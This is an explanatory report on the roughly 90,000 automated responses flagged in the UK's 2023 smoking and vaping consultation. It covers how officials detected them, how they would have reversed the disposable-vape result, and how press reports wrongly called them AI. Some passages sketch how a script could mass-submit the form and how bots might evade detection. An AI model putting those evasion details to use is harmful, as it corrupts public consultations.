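# The automated responses to the UK's 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping

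## What was the consultation, and who could answer it?

In autumn 2023 the UK government asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and curb vaping among children, and received 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), which ran the consultation for the UK Government and the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, concluded that bots had sent 90,835 of them, or 76%. A bot is a program that automates a task a person would do by hand, in this case filling in a web form, and it need not use artificial intelligence. DHSC excluded the flagged responses and analysed the remaining 27,921, which are "valid" only in the sense that they passed its checks. In October 2026 Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale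 bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), almost all the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

The number was already public by 2026, because DHSC had published it in January 2024 in the UK government's official response, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). It was easy to miss, because the executive summary mentions only "nearly 28,000 responses" and the larger total appears further down, under respondent demographics. Lynne Neagle, then a deputy minister in the Welsh Government, likewise gave only the figure of 27,921 in her statement that day. Maani and Gilmore worked from the published reports and a Freedom of Information request. The press then added the claim that the responses came from artificial intelligence, although nobody has identified the sender or the technology. The headline of International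 Business Times UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* (2026) is typical, and Bowthorpe (2026) made the same claim in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*.

### What a public consultation is for

In a public consultation, a government formally invites anyone to comment on a proposal before making a decision. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK*, an entry on a reference site about the tobacco industry, adds that consultations are conducted in writing and that any department or public body can launch one. Lancaster University's *Respond to government consultations*, a guide for the university's researchers, encourages academics to take part for the chance to inform policy, but warns that the government, unlike Parliament, does not publish individual responses. Outsiders normally see only the department's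 summary.

Under the UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018), departments should consult while a policy is still at a formative stage, avoid asking about matters on which they already hold a final view, and take the responses into account. On the web page that carries this guidance, *Consultation principles* (2012), officials also committed in 2018 to using more digital methods to reach a wider group of people. An online form open to everybody fits that aim.

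*Part 6 Consultation*, a guide on a website about the civil service, describes a true consultation as a chance to test whether a possible decision is sensible and practical, and says it "is not a referendum". On that view, ten thousand people who make the same point have contributed one point, which may be less useful than a single trading standards officer's explanation of why a rule would fail in practice.

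People choose for themselves whether to answer a consultation, usually because they care about the subject or somebody has urged them to reply, whereas a polling company chooses a sample that should resemble the population. The percentages from a consultation therefore may not reflect the views of the wider population. Governments still count the answers. DHSC published percentages for the closed questions (those answered by ticking an option), and ministers relied on them when they cited "widespread support" for several measures. Large numbers of automated responses can distort these percentages even if the responses contain no arguments.

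### The 2023 exercise

On 4 October 2023 DHSC published *Stopping the start*, a command paper (a policy document that ministers present to Parliament). The consultation opened on 12 October and closed at 11:59pm on 6 December. Health policy is devolved, and the command paper made proposals for England only, but the four administrations agreed that DHSC would consult across the UK.

The questions fell into three areas. The government's "smokefree generation" proposal was that nobody born on or after 1 January 2009 should ever legally be sold tobacco, which in effect raises the smoking age by a year every year. The government also asked about youth vaping, including flavours, packaging, shop displays, prices, nicotine-free vapes and disposable vapes. The enforcement questions, which only respondents in England and Wales could answer, were about on-the-spot fines for shops that sell to children.

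These matters were not all equally open. In the consultation document, the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping*, ministers described the case for change on smoking as clear and wrote that the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments "will bring forward legislation" on the age of sale. The King's Speech announced a bill on 7 November, a month before the consultation closed. On disposable vapes, the three governments were only "considering" restrictions, including a possible ban. The flagged responses therefore concentrated on a question that was still undecided, at least officially.

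A typical page of the online form had a closed question, with the options "agree", "disagree" and "don't know", and a free-text question. There were 27 free-text boxes, each with a limit of 300 words. Respondents could choose which questions to answer, so a response could range from a single ticked option to 8,100 words of text. Organisations, and individuals giving a professional view, could also upload documents, and 148 of them did.

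DHSC made one question compulsory, which required every respondent to disclose any direct or indirect links to the tobacco industry, or funding from it. It did so because the UK is a party to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, and Article 5.3 of that treaty obliges governments to protect health policy from tobacco industry interests. DHSC summarised the views of the 307 respondents who declared a link in its report, but disregarded them when it settled the policy. It asked no equivalent question about the vaping industry, although the consultation dealt at length with vapes and received responses from that industry, including some from retailers.

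DHSC knew little about who submitted each form. Its privacy notice lists age, place of residence, sex, gender identity, ethnic group, email address and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection to the website it contacts), none of which proves identity. Officials added the IP address to the notice after it was first published, according to the change log on the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* landing page. One stated purpose of collecting this information was to make it harder for one person to respond more than once.

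### The argument over disposable vapes

A vape, or e-cigarette, heats a liquid that usually contains nicotine into a vapour for the user to inhale. The consultation document defined a disposable vape as one that the user cannot recharge or cannot refill, so a device with a rechargeable battery still counts as disposable if the user cannot refill it.

The case for restricting disposable vapes was partly about children. Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), an anti-smoking charity, found that 20.5% of children in Great Britain had tried vaping in 2023, and that 69% of vapers aged 11 to 17 mainly used disposables. Price is probably one reason. The government put the average price of a disposable at £6, compared with £12 for a reusable kit with pre-filled pods and £40 for one with refillable cartridges.

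The other part was about rubbish. A disposable vape contains plastic, copper, rubber and a lithium battery, and YouGov research for the recycling organisation Material Focus found that people in the UK littered or binned almost 5 million a week. The batteries can ignite when a refuse lorry crushes them. The governments gave this environmental harm, rather than children's health, as their formal reason for considering restrictions, and Neagle gave the same reason when she announced the Welsh Government's support for a ban.

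Restricting disposable vapes could also affect smokers, since the government accepts that vapes help adults to quit. The UK had 6.4 million smokers in 2022, and smoking kills up to two-thirds of long-term smokers. Disposables are cheap and need no setting up, which makes them an easy first step away from cigarettes but also appeals to teenagers. ASH found that the share of adult vapers who mainly used disposables rose from 2.3% in 2021 to 31% in 2023, although that figure does not show how many were giving up smoking. The consultation document also cited American research that linked e-cigarette taxes to less vaping, but with a potential risk of more smoking among young people. That research looked at price rather than bans, but the concern about increased smoking applies to bans too.

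Opponents also feared the black market. Respondents with tobacco industry links raised this concern about a ban on disposables, and many others raised it about the plans for flavours, packaging and displays. Buyers who moved to illegal sellers might get worse products, since illegal vapes sold in Britain have turned out to contain lead and nickel. The dispute continued after the consultation. In *Think carefully before you sign this letter*, Bates (2026) lists the ban on "cheap, convenient disposables" among measures he regards as harassment of businesses that are good for health, and asks how any of them will reduce smoking.

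The UK government called the case for banning disposable vapes "finely balanced" before deciding on a ban. It responded to concerns about smokers by saying that adults could still buy reusable vapes. Whether that is enough depends on how many smokers who would have bought a £6 disposable will pay more for a reusable device instead of staying with cigarettes. The environmental argument depends less on this, because a lithium battery in a bin lorry is a hazard whoever threw it away. Many honest respondents had reason to oppose restrictions, so opposition alone did not suggest that a response came from a bot.

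### Who gave the valid responses

The 27,921 valid responses came from 896 organisations and 27,025 individuals, some of whom wrote in a professional capacity. The government had asked to hear from young people, parents, teachers, clinicians, academics, councils, shops, trade unions and the independent vaping industry. The British Medical Association (BMA), which represents doctors, replied and welcomed the smokefree generation proposals. On the closing day, DHSC put the number of responses at around 25,000, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Majority of public behind ‘smokefree generation’ plans, says government*. That is close to the final number of valid responses and far below 118,756, which suggests that officials were already excluding automated responses from their public count.

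The individual respondents were disproportionately middle-aged. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of them but only 26% of the population. The population figures in DHSC's table evidently include children under 13, who do not appear among the respondents; excluding those children raises the 26% to about 31%. Much of the consultation concerned vaping by young people, but only 248 respondents, under 1%, were aged 13 to 17. People aged 75 and over were also underrepresented, making up 2.4% of respondents but 8.7% of the population.

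Respondents were less skewed by geography. Scotland had 11.4% of individual respondents and 8.2% of the population, while Northern Ireland had 4.5% and 2.8%. Within England, the South West's share of respondents was well above its share of the population (16% against 10.1%), while London and the East of England were underrepresented.

Such imbalances can matter because opinion differed from place to place. On the tobacco age of sale, 79% of individuals in Northern Ireland agreed with the proposal, but only 51.4% in Wales. Weighting the four parts of the UK by population, however, changes the overall figure of 62.5% by less than a percentage point. A harder problem, which weighting by age or region cannot fix, is that people with no strong feelings about vapes generally don't respond to government consultations. Even with the bot responses removed, the valid responses therefore show the views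 of interested people rather than those of a representative sample of the public.

### Campaigns, astroturfing and bots

Officials can receive thousands of near-identical replies without a bot being involved. A campaign response comes from a real person who uses wording or a form supplied by an organiser, such as a charity, a trade body or a union. The letter that Bates urges his readers not to sign is similar: ASH drafted it in 2026 and invited supporters to add their names before it went to the government. Officials may learn little from the five-hundredth copy of a paragraph, but the person who sent it holds that view and was entitled to send it.

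Astroturfing is the practice of making a campaign run by an organised interest look like spontaneous public opinion. The name comes from a brand of artificial grass and plays on the term "grassroots". Astroturfing requires concealment but not software. A company that pays people to write in as unprompted members of the public is astroturfing, whereas a lone prankster who submits responses with a script is not. DHSC called the 90,835 responses fraudulent because it had concluded that programs submitted them. Nobody has shown that an organised interest was behind them, so there is not enough evidence to call them astroturfing as well.

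## What did the automated responses say, and how did they change the totals?

Almost every flagged response had three ticked answers and no written comment, and one of those answers opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. About four in five valid responses favoured restrictions, but if DHSC had counted the flagged responses too, about four in five respondents would have appeared to oppose them. DHSC announced the number of flagged responses in January 2024, but their content became public only in October 2026, when Maani and Gilmore's study came out.

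### What was public, and when

The first public sign of a problem may date from the consultation's first week. The change log on the UK government page shows that IP addresses were added to the privacy notice on 16 October 2023, four days after the consultation opened, but gives no reason. Officials may have noticed something odd by then, or they may have originally left IP addresses out by mistake.

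The UK government response, published on 29 January 2024, gave the totals of responses received, flagged and analysed. Officials wrote that they had "unambiguously identified" the flagged responses as coming from bots, and briefly explained how. They did not disclose which questions the bots had answered, or on which side, so nobody outside DHSC could tell whether the bots had supported or opposed the government's plans. Someone who read the document in 2024 would have learned that three-quarters of the responses were fake, but not that disposable vapes were the target.

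Some later statements also left out the larger total. In an answer republished on Parallel Parliament, a website that carries parliamentary records, DHSC said it had received nearly 28,000 responses, which is the number it analysed rather than the number it received.

Researchers who followed tobacco policy did notice the automated responses. In 2025 *Tobacco Control* published *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, which Gilmore co-wrote, a study of the arguments that tobacco and nicotine companies used against the bill. Its methods section mentions almost 120,000 submissions, of which around 90,000 were "suspected bots", a more cautious phrase than DHSC's. The same journal published Maani and Gilmore's study a year later.

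Nobody outside government had the automated responses themselves. The 2025 study relied on the responses of 13 named organisations, which a journalist had obtained through a Freedom of Information (FOI) request. *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus*, a study of how the industry argued against the disposables ban, also drew on an FOI request, because DHSC had not published the responses. Those documents showed what companies and trade bodies had written under their own names, but not what the bots had ticked.

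Maani, of the University of Edinburgh, and Gilmore, of the University of Bath, asked DHSC about the bots in their own FOI request and wrote a short report, "Examining the nature of bot responses to public health consultations". According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a detailed news report on the study, DHSC refused two broader requests before releasing a summary table and a spreadsheet (CSV) file with the content of responses.

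Maani and Gilmore used data that DHSC had already sorted into real and fake responses, and they had no means of checking that sorting. They described what the flagged responses contained and calculated what the result would have been if DHSC had treated every response as genuine. UK Research and Innovation, a public body, funded the work, and the researchers declared no competing interests.

### Three answers and no text

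Of the 90,835 flagged responses, 90,833 answered only three questions. Over 99.9% of those disagreed with restrictions on disposable vapes. The study also found that "the same number" said they had learned of the consultation through social media. None of the flagged responses contained free text.

These figures imply that nearly all the responses were copies of one another. Even if 90 responses gave a different answer about disposables and another 90 gave a different answer about social media, at least 90,650 would have given the same answer to both questions. The responses may have varied in the third answer, for which the figures are not public.

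The bots left most of the form blank, however its questions are counted. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* gives the number of questions as 71. The UK government's consultation document lists only 27, each with its own free-text box, so the higher figure presumably counts the boxes separately and includes questions about the respondents.

The flagged responses contained no written comments, so they could have affected the percentages DHSC calculated for the closed questions but not the themes it drew from comments. For individuals' comments, software grouped similar answers and at least two officials reviewed each set. Valid respondents who opposed restrictions did give reasons, mainly that smokers need vapes to help them quit and that the authorities should enforce the existing rules better.

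#### Which three questions?

The full list is not public, but the study's results identify two of the three questions. One asked whether "there should be restrictions on the sale and supply of disposable vapes". It was the fifteenth of the 27 questions in the consultation document, after those on the smoking age, flavours, shop displays and packaging. The other asked how the respondent had heard about the consultation. That question is not in the document, so it was probably one of the questions about respondents that DHSC put only on the online form.

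The third could be the compulsory question about links to the tobacco industry, since a person could not normally submit the form without answering it. It could also be the question on whether restrictions should take the form of a ban, which came straight after the one on restrictions. The University of Bath said almost all the flagged responses focused on "a single consultation question", which makes the ban question less likely, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a press release.

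DHSC withheld demographic data when it released the file, so the count of three may cover only the answers that DHSC disclosed. The bots may also have filled in an age or a place of residence.

#### How unusual were the answers?

The answer about social media is hard to interpret. Ordinary vapers who saw a post and clicked through would give it, but a program could select it just as easily. It would look out of place if few of the valid respondents had heard about the consultation through social media, but DHSC's report does not include those figures.

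DHSC broke down the valid answers on disposable vapes by place and type of respondent, and no group came close to opposition of over 99.9%. Among individuals, disagreement with restrictions was highest in Wales, at 26%, and lowest in Northern Ireland, at 8.1%. Among organisations that operated across the whole UK, 24% disagreed. Even among respondents who declared links to the tobacco industry, 64% of those who answered wanted restrictions.

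Near-unanimity does not prove that a bot submitted the responses, however. Campaign responses from real people can be just as uniform, and a real vaper who cared only about disposables could have ticked "disagree" on that question and left the other policy questions blank. DHSC based its judgement on how the responses arrived rather than on the opinion they expressed.

### How the result would have reversed

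Among valid respondents who answered the question on restrictions, 79.6% agreed, 18% disagreed and 2.4% did not know. Maani and Gilmore calculated that if DHSC had counted every response as genuine, 81.3% would have appeared to disagree. The other two percentages in the table's bottom row are estimated from that figure.

| Responses counted | Agree with restrictions | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
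| Valid only | 79.6% | 18% | 2.4% |
| Valid and flagged | about 18% | 81.3% | about 0.5% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by more than four to one among the valid responses. Including the fake responses would have reversed the result, with opponents ahead by more than four to one. It is a coincidence that the two ratios are similar, because the second depends on how many fake responses the sender submitted.

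Far fewer fake responses would have been enough to put opponents ahead. This calculation is not from DHSC or Maani and Gilmore, but it needs only the published percentages. If N valid respondents answered the question, 0.796N supported restrictions and 0.18N opposed them, so supporters led by 0.616N. Each fake response against restrictions cuts that lead by one, so opponents move ahead once there are more than 0.616N fakes. Since N is at most 27,921, the threshold is at most about 17,200, or 19% of the number that the bots sent.

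The bots sent more than five times as many responses as they needed to reverse the majority, so DHSC had to catch most of them to get even the direction of opinion right. If its checks had caught only 80%, roughly 18,200 fake responses would have stayed in the data, and opponents would still have slightly outnumbered supporters.

The study's figure of 81.3% also gives a clue to how many people answered the question. If all 27,921 valid respondents had done so, opposition in the combined total would have been about 80.7%. To get 81.3%, N has to satisfy

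(0.18N + 90,833) / (N + 90,833) = 0.813

which gives an N of about 26,800. On that reading, around 1,100 valid respondents, or 4%, skipped the question, and the threshold for a reversal falls to about 16,500. It is not the only possible reading. Among individuals alone, opposition was 18.4%, and adding the flagged responses to all 27,025 individuals also produces 81.3%. Maani and Gilmore may have left organisations out of the sum, in which case the figure reveals nothing about how many people skipped the question. The conclusion is the same either way.

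#### One result, not the whole consultation

Fake responses made up 76% of the total, but they would have distorted only the results for the questions they answered. DHSC calculated each percentage from the responses to that question, so a response that left a question blank had no effect on its result. The bots apparently did not answer the question on the tobacco age of sale, for example, so the result there (63.2% in favour, 32.2% against) would have been the same with or without them.

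If the only policy question the bots answered was the one on restricting disposable vapes, the combined results would have given officials good reason to look more closely, even if they had never heard of bots. Around 81% of respondents would have opposed any restrictions on disposable vapes, while 69% of those who answered the next question would have supported banning them outright. The question on restrictions would also have had well over 100,000 answers, while no other policy question would have had more than 27,921.

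The effect on the totals would be different if the unidentified third question was the one about a ban. Valid respondents were less united on that question, with 69% in favour, 26.2% against and 4.9% unsure, so about 12,000 fake responses against a ban would have been enough to reverse the majority. If all 90,833 had opposed it, the combined total would have shown about 83% against. The two results would then have agreed, and the only sign of the bots would have been the lopsided number of answers.

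### Why press reports give different figures

Reports of the study differ on several numbers, mostly for innocent reasons. The share of responses that DHSC flagged is given as 76% in most places but 77% in Bowthorpe's article. The share is 76.49%, which rounds to 76%, but rounding it first to 76.5% and then again gives 77%.

Coverage has also put support for restrictions at both 77% and 79.6%. DHSC's report gives the 79.6% figure, along with 79.3% for individuals and 69% for an outright ban. The 77% figure isn't in the report and may have been confused with the share of responses that came from bots.

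Sources also differ on how many questions the bots answered. The University of Bath mentioned one question and Bot Mutiny three, which is consistent if only one of the three was about policy. In the blog post *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, Black (2026), a Liberal Democrat councillor in Swansea, quotes a *Mirror* report that the bots "targeted multiple choice questions" and opposed the plans. The plural "questions" could suggest a broader attack on the vaping proposals than the study found.

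Some reports also blur the difference between restrictions and a ban. The headline in International Business Times UK describes a failed bid to stop the ban on disposables. A ban was one possible restriction, so a response that opposed all restrictions opposed a ban by implication. But not all of the 79.6% who supported restrictions favoured a ban, and the correct figure for the ban is 69%.

A more serious error was to credit researchers with finding the bots, which DHSC had found and reported 33 months before the study came out. According to the *Mirror* report that Black quotes, experts "made the discovery when they analysed 118,756 responses". International Business Times UK likewise presented the figure of 90,835 as something that researchers had found. The two university researchers took that figure from DHSC, so it still rests on the department's judgement alone. Readers of these reports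 might instead think that the researchers had examined all the responses and independently reached the same count.

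## How did officials identify them, and can the count be checked?

DHSC flagged responses whose data did not fit the way a person works through the online form. It added that many were duplicates and had arrived rapidly from a small number of IP addresses. The UK government response covers this in two sentences, and DHSC has not published the figures behind them. Outside researchers have seen the answers in the flagged responses but not the technical records, so they cannot repeat the count of 90,835. The answers do put some limits on how far off the count could be.

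### The survey-flow test

DHSC treated a response as fraudulent if its data was "incompatible with the survey flow followed by genuine respondents". The survey flow is the order of pages and questions that a person filling in the form by hand has to follow. Most questions were optional, but some steps were fixed. For example, the tobacco question was compulsory, and only people in England and Wales were asked the questions on fines.

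A program can break these rules without its author noticing. When somebody presses a button on an online form, the browser sends the answers to a server. A program can send the same kind of message without opening the form. If the author leaves out something the form would have supplied, such as a compulsory answer or a record of the earlier pages, the server may end up with data that nobody could have produced by hand.

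DHSC has not disclosed what was wrong with the data in this case. If the unidentified third question was not the compulsory one, more than 90,000 responses lacked an answer that the form required. Otherwise, the problem must have been something other than a missing required answer.

This is the strongest of DHSC's four signs because officials can apply it to a single response, without comparing it with others or deciding how many duplicates are too many. It also does not depend on the respondent's opinion, so it should catch a badly written bot on either side of the argument.

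Honest people could still fail the test occasionally. Someone might say they live in England, answer the questions on fines, then go back and change their answer to Scotland, leaving answers that a Scottish respondent should not have been able to give. A fault in the form could have a similar effect, as could differences between the English form and the Welsh one, which the government linked to on 20 October. Officials who knew how the form worked could probably have recognised these errors, but DHSC has not said whether it looked for them.

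### Duplicates, speed and shared addresses

DHSC wrote that the responses were "often" duplicated and sent at high frequency from few addresses. "Often" implies that some flagged responses lacked these signs. If so, DHSC must have identified those from the survey flow alone.

Duplicate responses are good evidence of a bot when they contain written answers. *Attack of the bots* describes an online survey of men who have sex with men, in which 24 respondents gave the same written answer about how using apps made them feel about themselves. The flagged responses to the consultation contained no comments, so officials could compare only the ticked answers and any personal details.

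Identical answers would be fairly strong evidence of automation if the bots had completed the whole form. Of the 27 questions in the UK government consultation document, 21 offered exactly three options, which allows more than 10 billion combinations for those questions alone. People with strong views would still match more often than they would by chance, since some will have rejected every proposal. But the question on restricting disposable vapes has just three options, so matching answers to that question alone are very weak evidence of automation.

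"Often duplicated" is a puzzling description if officials looked only at the answers, because almost all the flagged responses gave the same two answers on disposables and social media. Officials may also have compared details such as age or email address. Thousands of responses sharing an email address would be much harder to explain innocently than thousands sharing an opinion.

The high frequency is hard to assess without knowing when the responses arrived. If 90,835 responses were spread evenly over the eight weeks, one would have arrived every 53 seconds. The valid responses averaged about one every three minutes. Both rates are plausible in a country of 67 million people. The evidence must therefore come from short bursts or from the rate at which individual addresses sent responses, and DHSC has published nothing on either.

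Honest responses can also arrive in bursts, perhaps after a charity emails its supporters or just before a deadline. The survey in *Attack of the bots* received 13 responses in six months, then more than 500 in a single hour after its link appeared on social media. A popular post could have attracted that many real people. The answers were better evidence of bots, because they were often illogical or contradicted one another. A response consisting of only three ticks leaves little room for contradictions.

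More detailed timings can help identify bots. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions*, a study of a hangar fire in Tustin, California, describes bots that completed its survey unusually fast and started or finished many copies at exactly the same time. DHSC did not mention either kind of evidence.

Everyone in an office, university or hospital may share one IP address, as may many customers of a mobile network. If a health charity's staff all replied from the office, their responses could therefore look somewhat like a bot's, especially if they gave similar answers.

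DHSC has not said how many addresses it meant by "a small number", though the figure would settle much of this. If the flagged responses came from 100 addresses, each sent about 900 on average, which is hard to attribute to an office. On a mobile network, 900 people could share an address, but they would presumably have had mixed opinions and answered different parts of the form. DHSC could have checked whether the same addresses also sent ordinary responses, but it has not said whether it did.

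### The change to the privacy notice

The UK government change log shows that IP addresses were added to the privacy notice at 4:58pm on 16 October 2023, four days after the consultation opened. The log does not include a reason for the change or the date DHSC began collecting the addresses. The survey software may have recorded them from the start, in which case the notice was incomplete for four days. If DHSC began collecting them only on 16 October, officials could not have used IP addresses to check the earliest responses, though they could still have applied the survey-flow test.

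In the same notice, part of the UK government consultation document, DHSC promised to keep personal information for no more than a year after the consultation closed, and to ask SocialOptic, which hosted the form, to delete its copy at the same point. On that timetable, the IP addresses should have been deleted by December 2024, almost two years before Maani and Gilmore published their study. DHSC can keep anonymised information indefinitely, so it may still have a tally of how many responses came from each address. Without one, even an auditor with full access to DHSC's files might be unable to repeat the part of the work that used IP addresses.

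### What DHSC released

Maani and Gilmore tried to obtain the data behind the count under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to ask a public body for information it holds, subject to exemptions. According to Bot Mutiny, they first asked for all the responses, and DHSC refused because of the cost. A government department can refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would cost more than £600, which the rules equate to 24 hours of work.

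The researchers then asked only for the responses that DHSC had clearly identified as coming from bots. DHSC refused this too, because it considered the metadata and demographic data exempt under sections 24 and 31 of the Act. Metadata would mean technical records such as the time of a response and the sender's IP address.

Section 24 allows a public body to withhold information when this is necessary to safeguard national security. Section 31 covers information whose release would be likely to harm law enforcement, for instance by making it harder to prevent or detect crime. Under either section, the public body must also weigh the public interest in releasing the information against the public interest in withholding it.

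DHSC's detailed reasons are not public. It may reasonably have worried that the records would show the next sender how to avoid detection, although it had already described the four signs in its report. Public bodies can use both sections to protect computer security, so the refusal does not mean that the police or the intelligence agencies investigated the bots.

Finally, the researchers narrowed the request to the content of the responses, and DHSC released the summary table and CSV file. Outsiders can use these to look for duplicate answers, but duplicates are weak evidence of automation when responses are this short. Outsiders can't check the other three signs, which depend on records that DHSC withheld.

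Maani and Gilmore acknowledged that they could not verify the classification, but the University of Bath was less careful. At one point in its press release the university referred to "suspected bot activity", but under the headline it wrote that the two researchers had found that 76% of the responses were "bot-generated".

The Information Commissioner, who rules on complaints under the Act, considered a separate request about the consultation. DHSC had linked to material that was already public, said it did not hold some of the information, and withheld the rest. It relied on section 27(2), which covers confidential information from other states or international organisations, and section 35, which covers the formulation of government policy. The ICO's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2024), a decision dated 13 June, found that DHSC was entitled to withhold some of the information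 under section 27(2) and did not uphold the complaint. The published summary does not mention bots or sections 24 and 31, so the ruling does not settle whether DHSC was right to refuse Maani and Gilmore's requests.

### Could DHSC have discarded genuine responses?

Nobody outside government can confirm that DHSC "unambiguously identified" every flagged response, but the answers make some kinds of large-scale mistake very unlikely.

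A fault in the form or a shared connection could have led officials to discard at most about 110 honest responses, if the people affected had the same mix of opinions as the valid respondents. Roughly four in five valid respondents supported restrictions on disposable vapes, but over 99.9% of the 90,835 flagged responses opposed them, which leaves at most 90 that did not. Many honest respondents would also have answered more of the form, yet only two of the flagged responses departed from the pattern of three answers.

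A large error is possible only if nearly all the genuine people among the flagged responses opposed restrictions and answered almost nothing else. This could have happened if a campaign website asked its supporters one or two questions about disposable vapes, then used software to submit their answers to DHSC. The data would not have fitted the survey flow, and thousands of near-identical responses would have come rapidly from the website's few IP addresses. The responses would have shown all four of DHSC's signs, even though a real person had made each choice.

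There is no evidence that such a website existed. An organiser with 90,000 real supporters would also have had good reason to announce it, and to complain when DHSC discarded their responses. But the four signs show only how the responses reached DHSC, so they cannot by themselves rule out that real people were behind them. The withheld personal details might rule that out if they turned out to be blank or copied.

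The table shows estimates of how different error rates would affect the result for disposable vapes. These estimates assume that all 27,921 valid respondents answered the question and that every wrongly flagged person opposed restrictions.

| Share of flagged responses that were genuine | Agree with restrictions | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 18% |
| 1% | 77.1% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 68.5% | 29.5% |
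| 10% | 60.1% | 38.1% |
| 20% | 48.2% | 50.3% |

If 1% of the flagged responses were genuine, counting them would hardly have changed the result. If 10% were genuine, the public response would have looked much more divided, though supporters would still have had a clear majority. About a fifth would have to be genuine to reverse the result. DHSC would then have wrongly discarded some 17,000 opponents of restrictions while keeping about 5,000, missing more than three-quarters of the real opposition. An error that large is very hard to believe without something like the campaign website.

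DHSC was therefore probably right about nearly all of the flagged responses, but "unambiguously" is a strong word to use when the department will not release its evidence.

### Could bots have got through?

It is harder to rule out the opposite error, that officials counted some automated responses as genuine. A program that opens the form in a browser and clicks through each page would produce data that fits the survey flow. If it also worked slowly, varied its answers and used many IP addresses, it might show none of DHSC's four signs. The survey-flow test is good evidence that the responses that fail it were automated, but it does not prove that the rest came from people.

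Bots in other surveys have looked quite different from the ones DHSC caught. In *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, suspected bots left an average of 5% of questions blank, compared with 13% for probable humans, whereas the responses DHSC flagged were almost entirely blank. The Tustin survey's bots also wrote sensible answers to open questions, so the researchers could not spot them by looking for gibberish, as earlier researchers had. A bot that filled in most of DHSC's form with plausible comments would have looked like a careful human respondent.

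The effect of any automated responses that officials missed depends on which position they supported. If they opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, as the flagged responses did, real support was higher than DHSC reported. For example, removing 1,000 fake opposing responses from the valid responses would raise support from 79.6% to about 82.6%. Correcting such an error would have strengthened the case that ministers drew from the consultation.

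If officials missed bots that supported restrictions, the measure would have looked more popular than it was. Nobody has studied this possibility. Outsiders would need the valid responses to do so, and DHSC refused, on cost grounds, a request that included them. The majority would be false only if bots sent about 17,200 of the roughly 22,200 valid responses in favour, or 77%.

Fraud on that scale seems unlikely. The valid respondents opposed restrictions on vape flavours by 51% to 47%, which would be surprising if bots had filled in thousands of whole forms in favour of tougher rules. Bots that answered only the question on disposables would not have affected that result, but that question would then have far more answers than the questions around it. DHSC could easily check this by publishing how many people answered each question.

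After the study came out, a DHSC spokesperson told the *Guardian* that the department's controls "worked effectively in this case", as Bot Mutiny reported. The controls did stop a very large number of crude responses from distorting the result. But DHSC's count includes only the automated responses it caught, so it can't show whether others got through. Maani made the same point about future campaigns, telling the newspaper that "what we can't catch, we don't know about".

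## Is there evidence that AI was used?

There is no public evidence that AI generated the flagged responses. DHSC attributed them to "automated programmes", and a script of a few lines could have sent everything in the data DHSC released. The phrase "AI bots" first appeared in October 2026, in press coverage of Maani and Gilmore's study. AI may still have played some part, perhaps by helping somebody write the script, but that would not be detectable from three ticked boxes.

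### How "bots" became "AI bots"

In its January 2024 report, the UK government described the senders as "automated programmes, commonly known as bots", without mentioning AI. This is an ordinary use of the word "bot". *Bot armies in public consultations* (2018), an article in Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants, also describes bots as "automated software applications".

According to Bot Mutiny, Maani and Gilmore also wrote of bots and automated responses in 2026, and did not say what technology had produced them. The University of Bath used "bot-generated" and "automated" in its press release. It mentioned "social bots", which are programs that run social media accounts, only when describing earlier research on health misinformation.

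BMJ Group, which publishes *Tobacco Control*, used the term "AI bots" in its press release, as did the *Guardian* in its coverage. The *Guardian* also called the episode possibly "the first coordinated attempt to use AI to derail health policymaking" in the UK, a line that Bot Mutiny quotes. Maani and Gilmore had also described the episode as a first, but of "large-scale automated interference". The *Guardian* replaced automation with AI and interference with an attempt to derail policy, although the researchers had said that they could not establish the sender's intent.

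Other outlets used the label within hours. On the medical news site Doctors.net.uk, Bowthorpe spelled it out as "artificial intelligence bots" and presented this as the study's finding. Her article appeared on 27 October, the same day as the *Guardian*'s, so both probably took the term from the press release rather than from each other. She also quoted Maani, who did not mention AI but said the tools for distorting health debates were "likely going to grow in complexity". That would be consistent with the tools still being fairly simple.

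The headline of Sarwar (2026), *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*, attributed a three-year-old event to AI and put it in the present tense, while the summary quoted the researchers on "automated/bot interference". The *Mirror* used the term "AI robots". When Black relayed the *Mirror*'s report on his blog, he wrote that "the paper" said researchers had found AI robots. He meant the newspaper, but a hurried reader could easily think he meant the study.

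No new technical evidence prompted the change of wording. The only new data were the answers DHSC released under the FOI request. It withheld the metadata, which might have contained information about the software. Journalists may have had another tobacco story in mind. Three months earlier, *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) had reported an allegation by Dutch media that AI generated 30% of the responses to a European Commission consultation.

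### What it takes to send 90,000 copies of a form

Somebody with a little programming experience could probably have set this up in an afternoon. They would submit the form once by hand with three answers ticked, and use the browser's built-in tools to copy the message sent to the server. A script could then send that message repeatedly. Some forms give each visitor a new identifier, which the script would have to request before each submission. The script would not need to interpret the questions.

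At one submission a second, the whole job would take about 25 hours.

A script that skipped the earlier pages of the form could account for all four of DHSC's signs, but nobody has shown that the sender used one. The two flagged responses that did not follow the three-answer pattern could have been trial runs, or responses from real people that DHSC flagged by mistake.

Low-paid workers could also have submitted the responses. Canadian Government Executive describes "pushing hands", low-wage workers who do the same work as bots, often using automation tools, and find jobs on crowd-sourcing platforms. At 30 seconds a form, ten people working full-time could have submitted 90,835 responses in about two weeks. But workers who filled in the form by hand would have followed the survey flow, so DHSC's main test suggests that software was used.

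### What a language model would have added

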